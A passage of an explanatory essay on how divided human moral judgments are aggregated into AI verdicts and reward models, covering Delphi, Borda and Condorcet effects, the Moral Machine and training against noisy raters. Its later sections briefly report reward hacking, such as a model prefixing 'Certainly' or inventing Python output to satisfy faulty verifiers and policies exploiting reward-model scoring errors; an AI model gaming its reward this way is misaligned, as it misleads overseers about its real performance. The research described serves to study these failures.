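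A compromise also isn't necessarily closer to the truth. If one person rates an abortion 0 and another rates it 10, a shared rating of 5 may be a fair compromise, but it would be odd to conclude that the abortion was half acceptable. In an earlier experiment on factual questions, some of the same researchers found that combining answers from a few group discussions was more accurate than averaging the individual answers of a large crowd. They could measure that improvement because they knew the correct answers, whereas with the moral scenarios they could only measure agreement.

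Group discussion may also change the verdict without persuading anyone. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* notes earlier evidence that groups are more willing than individuals to break a moral rule for a better overall outcome. In some of those experiments, the same people became less willing again when they later answered alone. A developer would then have to choose either the group's verdict or the later private ones as the label, and the experiments don't show which is more likely to be correct.

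### Surprisingly popular answers

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule in 2017 that can overturn a mistaken majority. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many other people will give it. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. The correct answer, "no", therefore receives more votes than people predicted.

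Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if yes were correct, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People don't know which answer is correct, so each person predicts that between 60% and 90% will say yes, and the average prediction also falls in that range. If yes is correct, its actual share of 90% is above the average prediction. If no is correct, yes gets only 60%, which is below the average prediction, so no is surprisingly popular.

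For example, someone who initially considers both cases equally likely and treats their own answer as evidence would predict that 78% of people answer yes if they had answered yes themselves, and 66% if they had answered no. If 60% actually answer yes, the average prediction is about 73%, and the rule correctly selects no.

Suppose 60% of people say the teacher should report the friend, but on average they predict that 73% will say so. The rule selects silence. The minority may have noticed a good reason that most people missed, or people may have overestimated how many others would give the respectable answer. If people hide a prejudice, it would also be more common than predicted, and the rule could select it for that reason alone.

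Prelec and colleagues could test their rule on questions such as state capitals because they had an answer key. No similar test exists for disputed moral questions. Researchers could check whether surprisingly popular moral views become more common over the following decades, but this would only show whether the rule can forecast opinion. They could more modestly apply the rule to the facts behind a moral verdict, such as how often schools act on reports of bullying, and check its answers against records.

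Few moral datasets could support even an exploratory test, because such a test needs both each person's own verdict and their prediction. Social Chemistry 101, for example, has only the predictions.

### The dispute over Delphi

What a crowd's moral opinion is worth became a public dispute in 2021, when Jiang and colleagues released Delphi. People sent its online demo more than four million queries. They could enter a situation such as "killing a bear to please your child" and get a short verdict, in this case that it is bad.

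Talat and colleagues argue that a system which produces moral verdicts is making prescriptions, even if its builders only meant to describe what people think. They compare this approach with a contest in which the average of many people's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. An ox has a single weight that anyone can verify, and they consider it a category error to treat morality the same way.

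They also object that averages tend to preserve the status quo, whereas societies change their moral views through dissent and debate. They call deriving norms from stored judgments "populism without democracy" because it appeals to a majority without letting anyone argue back.

Jiang and colleagues replied to the first version of this critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), in a later version of their paper. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. They agree that showing everyone should follow the dominant opinion would take a further argument, which they say they don't offer. They also say that nobody should use Delphi to make real decisions.

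Jiang and colleagues also suggest that a realist could treat moral judgments like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, where the average may be closer to the truth than most individual guesses. An anti-realist could see the same judgments as material from which people construct morality. They take no position between the two views. The marble comparison holds only if people's errors largely cancel out, which is unlikely if culture or self-interest biases most people in the same direction.

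Jiang and colleagues have a stronger reply to another objection from Talat and colleagues, that conflicting judgments are an unsuitable basis for a consistent ethical system. They answer that moral philosophy normally starts from conflicting intuitions and works towards consistent principles. That is true, but philosophers do this by weighing reasons and revising their views, and Delphi's training had no comparable step.

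Delphi's own researchers didn't treat the crowd's opinion as final. They tested Delphi on statements giving various groups the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and counted every disagreement as evidence of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and with 0.2% when the wording was "should have the right". The researchers then collected more judgments on questions about identity to reduce the bias. This correction was sensible, but it relied on a moral standard that didn't come from the crowd.

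Both sides have a point about Delphi. The World Values Survey reports the percentage of people who gave an answer, while Delphi outputs "It's wrong", often about a situation that no one in its training data had judged. An output like "most American raters would probably call this wrong" would have fitted the researchers' stated aim much better.

More careful wording would matter less when another program uses Delphi's output. Jiang and colleagues cite later work in which researchers used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games towards social norms. There, a prediction of what people would say helps determine what the agent does, and a warning that the prediction is only descriptive does not affect the agent's training.

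## What a reward model learns from divided raters

Delphi gives its verdicts in words, whereas a reward model gives each option a score, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the gap between two scores sets the predicted split between raters. If 60% of raters say the teacher should report the friend who bullies students and 40% say the teacher should stay silent, the gap that fits best is

r(report) − r(silence) = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

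For a question that splits raters 95 to 5, the gap is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, about seven times as large. A reward model can therefore record how lopsided a vote was, but only if developers train it on all the votes. If they keep just the majority label, training pushes the two scores apart until something, such as a penalty on large scores, stops it.

### Conflict and doubt

The gap of 0.41 doesn't reveal why raters split. Three very different populations would produce it:

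| Population | Two raters give different answers | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose reporting and 40% always choose silence | 48% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses reporting 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| 20% always choose reporting and 80% have no preference, so they pick at random | 48% | 40% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes cannot distinguish such populations if raters have to pick a side, so collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help.

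Asking the same raters twice does help, because the difference between the two columns grows with settled disagreement. The controversial pair of kidney patients, at about 50% and 20%, falls between the first two rows, a little closer to the first. A "no preference" option would identify the case in the third row.

Developers might want to respond differently to each kind of split. Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out the noise when raters waver, tailoring answers to the user when raters have settled but opposed preferences, and asking for more information when many have no preference. Tailoring is easier to defend for matters of taste than for moral verdicts, but a developer can't decide whether to tailor answers without knowing which kind of split produced the score.

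### Three options and a Borda count

With more than two options, a reward model can rank an option first even though a majority of raters prefers another option to it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this through what it calls hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' answers but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks options by a voting rule called Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to each other option, averaged over those options.

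Suppose the teacher could also talk to the friend privately. Of the raters, 55% rank reporting first, a private talk second and silence last. The other 45% rank a private talk first, silence second and reporting last.

| Option | Preferred to reporting | Preferred to a private talk | Preferred to silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the friend | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| Talk privately | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
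| Stay silent | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

Reporting wins both of its head-to-head votes, but a private talk has the higher Borda count. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put a private talk 0.53 above reporting and silence 0.99 below reporting. With a gap of 0.53, the formula predicts that 63% of raters prefer a private talk to reporting, but only 45% do.

The error comes from fitting three votes with one scale. At the best fit, each option's predicted shares add up to the same total as its actual shares, even if the individual shares are wrong. The model predicts that a private talk gets 63% of the vote against reporting and 82% against silence, which adds up to the actual total of 145%. Raising an option's score raises its predicted share against every rival, so the option with the higher total must have the higher score.

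The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that training can adjust each option's score independently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which some answers come up more often than others. Under that version, a private talk scores highest in the teacher example only if silence makes up more than 10% of the answers drawn for comparison. Below that, reporting scores highest. A language model usually writes the answers, so how often it suggests silence could decide whether a private talk or reporting gets the higher reward, even if no rater's opinion changes.

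Near-duplicate answers have a similar effect, because ten paraphrases of "say nothing" count as ten competing answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

Replacing the votes on each pair with a majority label also changes the rule. Training then ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win (the Copeland rule), and reporting comes first with two wins. A developer might take the majority vote to clean the data without realising that it changes which option the reward model favours.

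### Whether the compromise is a fault

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, offers arguments for and against the Borda count. In its favour, the rule chooses a private talk, which every rater ranks first or second, over reporting, which 45% rank last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as rewarding broad acceptability. The classic objection is that it therefore favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

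*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues against the Borda count with an example of five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, even though a majority prefers blue to each of the other colours.

The right choice for a moral judge depends on its target. If the judge is supposed to name the option that a majority prefers to each alternative, a private talk is wrong. If it has to predict one rater's choice between reporting and a private talk, it should pick reporting and be right 55% of the time, the prediction ceiling for that pair. The reward model would pick a private talk and be right 45% of the time. If there is a correct answer, we can't tell from the votes which rule is more likely to find it.

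The Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would slightly prefer other content, but a minority needs the grant to afford college. Training on all the users' votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, even if mentioning it would benefit users more on average.

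Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always identify the option with the highest average value to raters from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. They also show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. They point out that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, since people with extreme views would then have more influence.

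Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average value could be lost in the worst case. They assume that each rater assigns every answer a value from 0 to 1 and chooses between answers by a Bradley–Terry formula, which multiplies the difference in value by a number representing how decisive raters are. If that number is 5, a rater who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Yet if each rater makes only one comparison, every possible training method has some population for which it achieves at most about 39% of the best attainable average value.

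As raters become more decisive, the Borda rule can guarantee at most about half the share of the best average that the best method, Nash learning from human feedback, can guarantee. Nash learning trains a policy to do as well as possible in pairwise votes against any rival policy. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can do much worse once developers limit how far the policy may drift from its starting model, because its worst-case loss can then grow exponentially with raters' decisiveness.

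Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the starting model tends to give. They find that without this mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards does nearly as well as any method can. Haghtalab worked on both papers, and the second is better read as explaining the earlier result than as retracting it. It gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of the starting model's own answers. But all of these results concern average benefit to users, which gives more weight to people with stronger preferences, and it isn't obvious that moral questions should be settled that way.

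Raters could also exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. Out of every 100 raters, 55 favour reporting. If 36 of them claimed to prefer silence to a private talk, the total for a private talk would fall to 1.09, and reporting would win with 1.10. Paid raters who see a few random pairs are unlikely to manage this, but an organised group that knew how its votes would be used might.

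### Unanimous votes and cycles

Real reward models can't give every answer an independent score, because they must also score answers no rater has seen. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple reward model in which each answer has a fixed list of numerical features and its score is a weighted sum of them. They tested two requirements. If every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. If some set of weights produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, training should find that ranking.

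Bradley–Terry training can fail both. The first failure is more surprising, since the Borda count itself never ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less. It happens because the model must use the same weights for every comparison, so training may lower the total penalty by fitting many other comparisons well while getting the unanimous one backwards.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy later showed that reweighting the usual penalty can also meet them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violated the requirements less often than Bradley–Terry training on synthetic and real preference data.

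Sometimes there is no majority ranking to follow. Suppose a third of raters rank reporting first, then a private talk, then silence. Another third rank a private talk first, then silence, then reporting. The rest rank silence first, then reporting, then a private talk. Two thirds of raters prefer reporting to a private talk, two thirds prefer a private talk to silence, and two thirds prefer silence to reporting. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it can arise even when each rater is consistent.

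The three Borda counts are equal, so a reward model gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. A judge that learned each pair separately would correctly predict a random rater's choice 67% of the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can represent cyclic preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then C cannot score higher than A.

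*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends a rule called a maximal lottery, which would choose each option a third of the time in this case. If one option beat all the others, the rule would choose it every time. The lottery breaks a cycle fairly, but two teachers in identical situations could get opposite advice.

### A voting system for the Moral Machine

A reward model aggregates opinions without anyone having to choose a voting rule. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, made that choice explicit. They used 18,254,285 decisions by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website to build a system that decides whom a self-driving car should spare:

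1. Collect each visitor's choices between pairs of outcomes, about 14 per person.
2. Fit a separate model to each visitor, with 23 weights for features such as the number of girls, doctors or dogs and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.
3. Average the 1.3 million sets of weights into a single summary model, because a car with failed brakes has no time to consult them all.
4. In an emergency, score the available outcomes with the summary model and choose the highest.

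They prove that a large class of voting rules, including Borda and Copeland, would all choose this outcome on the summary model. The two rules in the teacher example now seem to agree only because averaging has replaced a divided population with something like a single wavering voter. Such a voter couldn't reproduce the raters' votes on the teacher's options. Someone who leans slightly towards reporting over a private talk, and always prefers a private talk to silence, would nearly always prefer reporting to silence, but only 55% of the raters do.

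To test the averaging step, the researchers compared the summary model's decisions with a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. So averaging lost little of what was in the individual models, but the test doesn't show how well those models represented the visitors. Many different sets of 23 weights fit 14 answers equally well. In simulations with known preferences, decisions based on the fitted models matched the intended ones 84.3% of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% when each had made 100.

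Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few, and that some features, such as gender and profession, perhaps shouldn't count. They also expect averaging to cancel out much of the noise from hasty or uninformed answers, though it wouldn't remove shared prejudices.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that the Moral Machine was meant to describe people's preferences, but some of its researchers then proposed using the answers to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues call these decisions only "credible", and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that they never equate a credible decision with an ethical one. Their system at least has a stated rule that critics can examine, and it keeps a model of each voter until the third step, whereas ordinary reward models pool everyone's votes from the start.

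### How well reward models predict raters

Most evidence on the accuracy of reward models comes from general preference data, where raters choose between chatbot answers for many different reasons. Training chatbots on such preferences became standard in 2022, when OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT and showed that people could prefer a small model trained on human feedback to a much larger one trained without it. That year, Anthropic released a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two answers and others had picked the less harmful one.

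Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's data. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices correctly predicted 72.6% of new ones. Adding the harmlessness choices reduced this to 68.2%, because the model's input did not show which question a rater had been answering. The combined model also scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of tests with prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on harmlessness alone. Developers therefore create some of the apparent disagreement between raters by mixing answers to different questions.

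More recent accuracy figures vary widely. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a proprietary reward model predicted which answer people preferred in 72% to 88% of cases, depending on the subject, and a public one in 57% to 71%. Both did best on mathematics. These figures exclude ties, which makes the task easier. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models with public rankings of 7,350 things and found an average rank correlation of 0.29. If there are no ties, the models ordered a random pair of things as people did about 64% of the time. We can't say how much of the error was avoidable without knowing how often people agreed with each other on these items.

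Researchers sometimes calculate the wrong limit. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between graphic designs, five raters judged each pair, and on average 74.1% of them agreed with the majority. *TASTE* treats this figure as an upper bound for models that predict the majority's choice. It is closer to an estimate of the upper bound for predicting a single rater's choice, and it is too high even for that, because an average of 69% of five raters would be in the majority if they all chose at random.

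Disagreement among raters doesn't explain the errors that video reward models made on the *IsoVRBench* (2026) test. People chose the expected video in 84% to 100% of pairs, depending on how the researchers had altered the videos, and outscored the best model on every type of alteration. On two types that reused frames, people scored 93% and 100%, while the median model did worse than guessing.

*Diverging Preferences* tested whether reward models can detect the items that divide people. It used two collections of paired chatbot answers, with three to five raters per pair. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. A reward model that detected these pairs would give the two answers similar scores.

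Reward models mostly didn't learn to score two answers closely when raters disagreed about which was better. In one model, trained to predict helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale, scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 when raters agreed on the better one and 1.22 when they diverged. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average difference was 1.34, so the model separated the answers in the most divisive pairs slightly more than in divided pairs generally.

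That model had learned from aggregated labels, which hide the splits. Training Bradley–Terry models on every vote made them less confident overall, not just on divided pairs, where a 60 to 40 split should give a gap of only 0.41. In one collection, the average predicted probability for the preferred answer fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed, and predictions for divided pairs were still similar to those for agreed ones. A reward model scores new answers without any votes, so it has to predict disagreement from the text alone. Models that predict a range of scores for each answer did better at this, both in this study and in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

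Moral disagreement might be easier or harder for a reward model to detect than the disagreements in the two collections. More than 75% of those involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, and only a minority concerned safety or whether the chatbot should have refused.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Even a judge that predicts every majority verdict might reach those verdicts for reasons the raters wouldn't accept. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. Three raters from a pool of five gave a verdict on each item. In three parts, they also chose from a list of moral grounds, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises. Seven language models did the same task.

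Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items, and four smaller open models matched it on 79% to 86%. Pairs of raters agreed 88% of the time, which implies that about 18% of the majority labels came from a 2 to 1 vote. Many of the leading models' errors could be on those items, where a different panel might have reached the opposite verdict.

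The grounds matched less well. For everyday wrongs, the researchers measured the overlap between two lists of grounds as the number of shared grounds divided by the number that appear in either list. The overlap averaged 0.35 between a rater and a model, but only 0.42 between two raters. The models' grounds were therefore not much further from a typical rater's than another rater's would be, so low overlap alone is weak evidence that the models reason differently from people. The three leading models overlapped far more with one another, at 0.69.

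The stronger evidence is that the models differed from raters in a consistent direction. In one part of ETHICS, the task is to judge whether an excuse releases someone from a duty. In one item, a driver asked about paying at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All three raters and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the raters said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across this part, raters chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the models chose "morally wrong" more than half the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than raters did.

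There were only five raters, all from broadly similar Central European backgrounds, so one or two people's habits could explain part of the difference. Machidon and colleagues also caution that the reasons in a model's output may not be what caused its verdict.

A reward model trained on verdicts alone would get the same label for the toll-booth excuse whichever ground the raters used, but the two grounds could lead to different verdicts on a new case. In one example, someone asked about walking the dog soon replies, "No because I walked him yesterday." Walking a dog isn't wrong, so a judge that looks only for wrongdoing in an excuse might accept this one. All the raters rejected it as irrelevant, but one of the open models accepted it.

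## What happens when a model is trained against a disputed reward

After building a reward, developers train a policy to earn more of it. The effect of disagreement on this training is easiest to follow without a reward model, so suppose a randomly chosen rater scores each answer, giving 1 if they agree with its verdict and 0 if they don't.

### A random rater as a noisy verifier

If the target is the population's majority verdict, a random rater is a verifier that makes mistakes. On an easy question in the hypothetical survey of 100 dilemmas, a rater approves the majority verdict 95% of the time (the true-positive rate) and the opposite verdict 5% of the time (the false-positive rate). The difference measures how informative the rater is:

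J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

Statisticians call this Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. A rater picked at random has a J of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on an easy question and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on a hard one.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the number of judgments needed to guarantee a given confidence is proportional to 1/J². A hard question with J = 0.2 therefore needs (0.9/0.2)², or roughly 20, times as many judgments as an easy one with J = 0.9. The real difference is larger because raters' verdicts also vary less on easy questions, and a hard question needs about 100 times as many judgments to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio.

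Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to training. They studied GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to a question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. If w is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, it changes over time at the rate

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

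where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone decides whether errors become rarer or more common.

In the survey, w is the chance of giving the minority verdict. A policy that starts undecided moves towards the majority 4.5 times more slowly on a hard question than on an easy one. Near the end, when rewards on easy questions hardly vary, the policy takes about ten times as long on a hard question to reach the same small w. But w keeps falling towards zero on both kinds of question. Rad and colleagues use the phrase "rate, not fate" to say that a J of 0.2 delays the result without changing it.

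In a test of this, a small model was trained to write Python programs on deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. With J at 0.3, however, the model finished well below its score with clean rewards, so a delay can look much like a permanent loss in a training run of limited length.

The sign of J depends on which verdict it is measured against. If the minority is right about a hard question, a random rater's J for the correct verdict is −0.2, and training the policy toward the majority verdict moves it away from the correct one.

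### Random errors and shared errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers, mostly in mathematics and programming. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

Random errors mostly slow learning. In one cited study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which gives an average J of 0.2, the same as for the survey's hard questions. The model's test score still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when no rewards were reversed. Other models were less robust, and one collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used models from the Qwen family, so these results may not hold for other model families.

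That study reversed all the rewards for a question together, which resembles storing one rater's verdict per question and reusing it. On about 40% of the survey's hard questions, the stored verdict would be the minority's, and the model would be rewarded for matching it each time the question was repeated. The mathematics model could overcome the reversed rewards because the corrupted questions had nothing in common and it learned the right method from the others. But moral errors may follow a pattern that a model could also learn, for example if raters go wrong wherever the right answer would cost them money.

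In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors of this kind on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One faulty verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin its answers with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving at 64% accuracy, compared with 86% under a correct verifier. Another faulty verifier accepted any answer containing "python". The model began writing Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

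Verifiers that wrongly rejected correct answers did less damage, because the model learned to avoid whatever they rejected. Raters who share a weakness, such as approving any verdict that includes warm words about everyone involved, would be more like the verifier that accepts "Certainly".

A positive average J can hide errors that most raters share. If the survey's majority is right on the 60 easy questions and wrong on all 40 hard ones, a random rater's J for the correct answer, averaged over the survey, is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.46. A policy that learned each question separately would end up wrong on every hard one, even though the average looks usable as a signal.

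*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a similar pattern in programming, where the tests accepted some faulty programs. Training on these tests barely changed the model's overall performance on new problems. But close to half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could have identified beforehand. The errors didn't spread during training, but in two of the three model families they didn't shrink either.

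Replacing human raters with several language models may not help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges gave only about as much information as two independent judges would.

### Models that outperform their supervisors

A model can still outperform the people or models that supervise it. In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than its supervisor, especially when the training also encouraged it to favour its own confident answers. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. The improvement was much smaller when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

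Those models are now several generations old, but the explanation still applies. A capable model already has some grasp of the task, and training on labels that are right more often than not can bring out that ability. The supervisor's scattered mistakes are harder to learn than the rule behind its correct answers.

For moral verdicts, this argument works well when the target is the majority's view. A single rater in the survey agrees with the majority 81% of the time, and a policy trained on enough raters could almost always match it. If the target is the correct answer, the argument works only if raters' mistakes are scattered rather than shared. A strong model may well learn a shared prejudice more accurately than a weak one. Burns and colleagues could tell an improvement from a well-learned mistake because they had the correct labels.

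### Why the minority verdict disappears

Training for reward also changes how often a policy gives each verdict. The policy is rewarded for agreeing with a random rater, so its best strategy is to always give the majority verdict, which reaches the prediction ceiling. If 60% of raters say the teacher should report the bullying friend, a policy that always recommends reporting gets an average reward of 0.60, while one that copies the raters' split gets 0.52. Even on a 51 to 49 split, a policy trained long enough would give the same verdict every time.

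*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the same effect when a policy maximises a reward model's scores. The reward model may have recorded the split perfectly, as a gap of 0.41 between the two scores, but reproducing the split does not increase the policy's reward.

This is a fault only for some purposes. A judge meant to name the majority's verdict should name it every time. But when a model advises millions of people, each user hears a confident recommendation, and none learns that 40% of raters would have advised the opposite.

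Developers could reward a third answer, such as saying that people reasonably disagree. If that answer always earned 0.7, the best policy would use it on hard questions, where choosing a side earns 0.6, and would still choose a side on easy ones, where doing so earns 0.95. If it earned 0.5, the policy would never use it. The reward developers set for this answer therefore determines how divided people must be before the model says they disagree.

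Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied reward schemes of this form in *Honesty Is a Race*, where one answer earns a fixed reward and another earns a larger one only if a checker accepts it. In one experiment, a model received a fixed reward for saying "I don't know" to mathematics problems. To a first approximation, models kept attempting an answer when their chance of success multiplied by the reward for success exceeded the reward for "I don't know".

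Some models that started slightly below this threshold kept making attempts because practice raised their success rate. On logic problems, the researchers then replaced the checker with one that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. Every model below the threshold stopped attempting the problems. A divided panel is more like these random rewards than the original checker, because better reasoning about the teacher won't lift approval above 60% unless the model becomes better at persuading raters.

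### What the starting model changes

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can preserve some of the split. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the best policy under this penalty as the starting model tilted towards higher rewards. With two verdicts, Zeng and colleagues' formula for it becomes

new odds = starting odds × e^(gap in reward / β)

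The table shows this for a policy that starts out undecided and is rewarded according to a random rater's approval, so the gap is 0.2 on a hard question and 0.9 on an easy one.

| Penalty strength β | Policy gives the majority verdict, hard question | Policy gives the majority verdict, easy question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

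A penalty (β) of 0.5 reproduces the 60 to 40 split on hard questions, but the policy then gives the majority answer too rarely on easy ones. A penalty of 0.3 fits the easy questions but not the hard ones. Bradley–Terry scores would reproduce both splits at a penalty of 1, with a gap of 0.41 between the two answers on hard questions and 2.94 on easy ones.

Even that match occurs only if the starting model recommends reporting and silence equally often. If it recommended silence 80% of the time, the trained policy would recommend reporting only 27% of the time, although 60% of raters favour reporting. The penalty preserves the starting model's tendencies, which come from its earlier training and not from the raters.

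*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes a model towards a single answer. The penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it, so developers have to tune it carefully. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a penalty weight (β) of 0.3 kept a small model's solutions to one planning task about as varied as they had been before training. On a mathematics task, the model solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts at the same setting, compared with 82% under a method that rehearsed earlier solutions instead.

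### Small gaps and large errors

So far the rewards have reflected raters' views accurately, but a reward model also makes errors. Suppose its estimate of the gap between two verdicts has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. It would then rank the verdicts in the wrong order about 0.2% of the time on an easy question, where the true gap is 2.94, and 34% of the time on a hard question, where the gap is 0.41.

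Because of these errors, a policy trained without a penalty would give the minority's answer every time on about 14 of the 40 hard questions. Its accuracy at predicting a random rater's answer would fall only from 81% to 78%, so a developer watching that figure might not notice the problem.

The policy can also change its wording. If errors vary between wordings by the same amount, the highest-scoring of 100 wordings of a verdict will beat the typical one by about 2.5 points. That is six times the gap between the two sides of a hard question, so training could reward wording that errors happen to favor far more than it rewards the majority's verdict.

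Training against an imperfect reward improves a policy's answers up to a point, after which the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this general problem over-optimisation. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small policy trained against a model that graded its reasoning steps fell from 71% to 31% on school mathematics.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model can give equally correct answers very different scores. When the question was to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles. Jack Sock, who had not won a title, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. A policy can learn such preferences among equally good answers, and the researchers argue that these may be easier to learn than real differences in quality.

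Their remedy is to treat two scores as tied when the gap between them is small relative to the reward model's uncertainty. In their experiments, this reduced how much the policy exploited irrelevant features and often produced better policies. But on a hard moral question, the gap of 0.41 might be small enough to count as a tie. Training would then stop pushing the policy towards either verdict, and the policy would keep the starting model's answer. That seems better than amplifying an error, but it also discards the information that a real majority of raters favoured one verdict.

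### How models compare with people

If these arguments are right, trained models should be more one-sided than people on hard cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tested this on 1,618 of its Reddit dilemmas, which had 51,776 human judgments in total. The researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each dilemma and discarded those it still identified as coming from the forum. They asked each of ten language models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared how often the models and the people found the behaviour acceptable.

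When people largely agreed, the models' shares were close to theirs. When people were split almost evenly, the average difference was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for a panel that pooled several models. In these cases, the models often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable". Telling them to answer as people of various ages and genders didn't help.

Part of this pattern would appear even in a model that always gave the majority's verdict. Its share of "acceptable" verdicts would differ from people's by 0.05 on a dilemma that split them 95 to 5 and by 0.4 on one that split them 60 to 40. A large difference on divided dilemmas therefore doesn't show that a model gives the minority's verdict. The tendency to answer "acceptable" is better evidence of bias, because it should sometimes lead a model to give the minority's verdict.

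The models' reasons were also less varied. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, whereas people's top ten made up 35%.

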